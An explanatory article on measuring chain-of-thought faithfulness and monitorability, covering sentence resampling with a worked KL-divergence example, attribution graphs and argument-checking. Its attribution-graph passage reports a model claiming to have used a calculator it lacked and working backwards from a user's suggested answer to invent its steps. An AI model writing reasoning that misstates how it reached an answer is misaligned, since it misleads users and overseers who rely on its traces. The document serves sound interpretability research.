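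Another measure of faithfulness doesn't use a hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a second model that sees a question, the first model's answer and its trace, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question. A trace scores well if it makes these predictions more accurate. For example, the second model could predict from step 3 of the blood-test trace that the first model would also report an added alkalosis at a ratio of 1.5, which a model with the right threshold wouldn't do. If the prediction is right, the developer has learned something true about the first model from the wrong step.

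### Resampling from a sentence onward

These tests assess a trace as a whole. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much each sentence matters by having the model regenerate the rest of the trace many times.

1. Keep the sentence. The model continues 100 times from just after it, and the researchers record the final answers.
2. Replace the sentence. The model continues 100 times from just before it, writing a new sentence in its place.
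3. Filter. Software drops the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare. The researchers measure how far the two sets of answers differ.

Let q(a) be the share of runs ending in answer a when the sentence stays, and p(a) the share when a sentence of different meaning replaces it. The score adds up one term for each possible answer:

importance = Σ p(a) × log[p(a) / q(a)]

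This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same frequencies. In these invented figures for step 3 of the blood-test trace, 40 of the 100 replacements repeated the wrong threshold in different words, so 60 remain.

| Final answer | Step 3 kept | Step 3 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Acidosis and alkalosis | 90 of 100 | 15 of 60 |
| Acidosis alone | 10 of 100 | 45 of 60 |

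With natural logarithms, the score is:

0.25 × log(0.25 / 0.90) + 0.75 × log(0.75 / 0.10) = −0.32 + 1.51 = 1.19

The filter makes a large difference. If the 40 similar runs had also split 90 to 10 and stayed in the calculation, the score would be only 0.49.

Suppose the trace also contained a false remark that the patient's chloride is high, and replacing it changed the split from 90:10 to 88:12. That remark would score 0.002. Both sentences are wrong, but correcting the remark would barely affect the diagnosis. The score doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, so a developer needs to see the frequencies too. The score also becomes unreliable when few replacements pass the filter.

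Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. On average, plans and expressions of doubt scored higher than recalled facts and calculations. An older method, which interrupts the trace and makes the model answer immediately, scored calculations highest. That older method underrates early sentences that set up a calculation, because the trace is interrupted before the result appears.

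In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, declined until sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead. The chance then rose sharply.

Sentence 13 is only a plan, so ReasonDiag's filter for checkable claims would probably exclude it. An error checker would flag the earlier multiplication mistake, even though the final answer was still correct. A display that marks only false statements can therefore miss the sentence that most affected the answer.

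The same runs can show how one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues measure how often the later sentence appears when the earlier one is kept, then subtract how often it appears when the earlier one is replaced. In another trace, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a particular rechecking sentence by 0.32. This difference is better evidence of influence than a list of premises, though it includes indirect effects.

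Their free web interface draws a trace as a graph, with larger circles for more important sentences and dashed lines where one sentence affects another. Users can point at a sentence to see its alternatives.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so 100 runs per sentence comes to about 14,400 runs for one trace. Traces are about 4,200 tokens long and runs start halfway through on average, so the total is roughly 30 million tokens. A developer who tests only one suspicious sentence needs just 200 runs.

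The method also requires a model that can continue from a partial trace. Its results are easy to read too much into. A low score may mean only that the model can reach the same answer by another route. A high score shows that a sentence affected the answer, but not why the model wrote it. In the dosing example, changing 77 to 70 might change the total even if the model originally wrote 77 to match the note.

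### Graphs of internal features

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity to find out why it wrote a sentence. Seq2Seq-Vis did this by listing training sentences with similar internal vectors. Attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, instead describe this activity in terms of features. A feature is a unit that tends to be active when a particular concept, such as Texas, is present. Researchers label each feature by reading texts in which it is active.

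Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained 30 million features to stand in for them. For a given prompt, software then traces which features influenced the next token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of each link in such a graph as:

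link strength = activation of the source feature × its influence on the target

If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and an influence of 0.5 on a feature for saying "Austin", the link has a strength of 2. Software removes the weak links, and a researcher groups related features by hand.

In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although it wrote only the answer. The model also used a shortcut that led to "Austin" without this step.

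Lindsey and colleagues then compared three written calculations. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8.

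The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features involved and by changing the suggested answer. The written steps consistently changed to reach the new suggestion, while the square-root trace always reached the correct result. The second check doesn't require access to the model's internal values, so developers can also use it on closed models.

The graph could not show why the model drew on the suggestion, because that depends on attention, which is held fixed in the 2025 graphs. Developers can make similar graphs for open-weight models with the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and explore them on the website Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia has since added graphs that include attention for a small Qwen model.

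Fully annotating one of these graphs can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Each graph explains the choice of one token, so annotating even one graph per sentence could take 144 hours or more for a trace of 144 sentences. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

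Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini do the grouping for between 3 and 61 cents per graph. It found the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing those features made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. But the researchers knew which intermediate step to expect, and the questions and the model, Gemma-2-2B, were simple. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

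Other researchers have begun to apply such graphs to written reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one for each step to check whether the step is correct. For now, resampling is more practical for most developers because it doesn't require interpreting features.

### Records and arguments

A trace display can only work with the text that a provider releases. Chen and colleagues note in their appendix that ReasonDiag can still check a summary with dozens of steps, though in less detail. The results would describe the summary, so a step that looks unsupported may depend on a premise that appears only in the full trace. As of March 2026, xAI showed summaries in its chat product and gave programmers no readable reasoning.

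The structured paths that Xiang and colleagues request for VeriLLMed may be no more faithful than an ordinary trace, but a developer can test them. For the path "pruritus → eczema", the developer could remove the itching from the question. If the model still diagnoses eczema, the diagnosis didn't depend on that step.

A trace can be worth checking as an argument even if it isn't a record of how the model reached its answer. Mathematicians can accept a proof without knowing how its author found it. A physician deciding whether to act on a diagnosis mainly needs to know whether the evidence supports it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) similarly recommends that people keep using traces to communicate, but verify them separately before treating them as explanations of a model's behaviour.

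The reply works best where a sound argument settles the answer, as in a proof or a dose calculation. It is weaker for estimates and close decisions, where a model can write a reasonable case for any of several answers and choose one for a reason it leaves out, as in the giraffe example. It also doesn't help a developer decide what to repair, which requires changing the suspect step or the input and running the model again.
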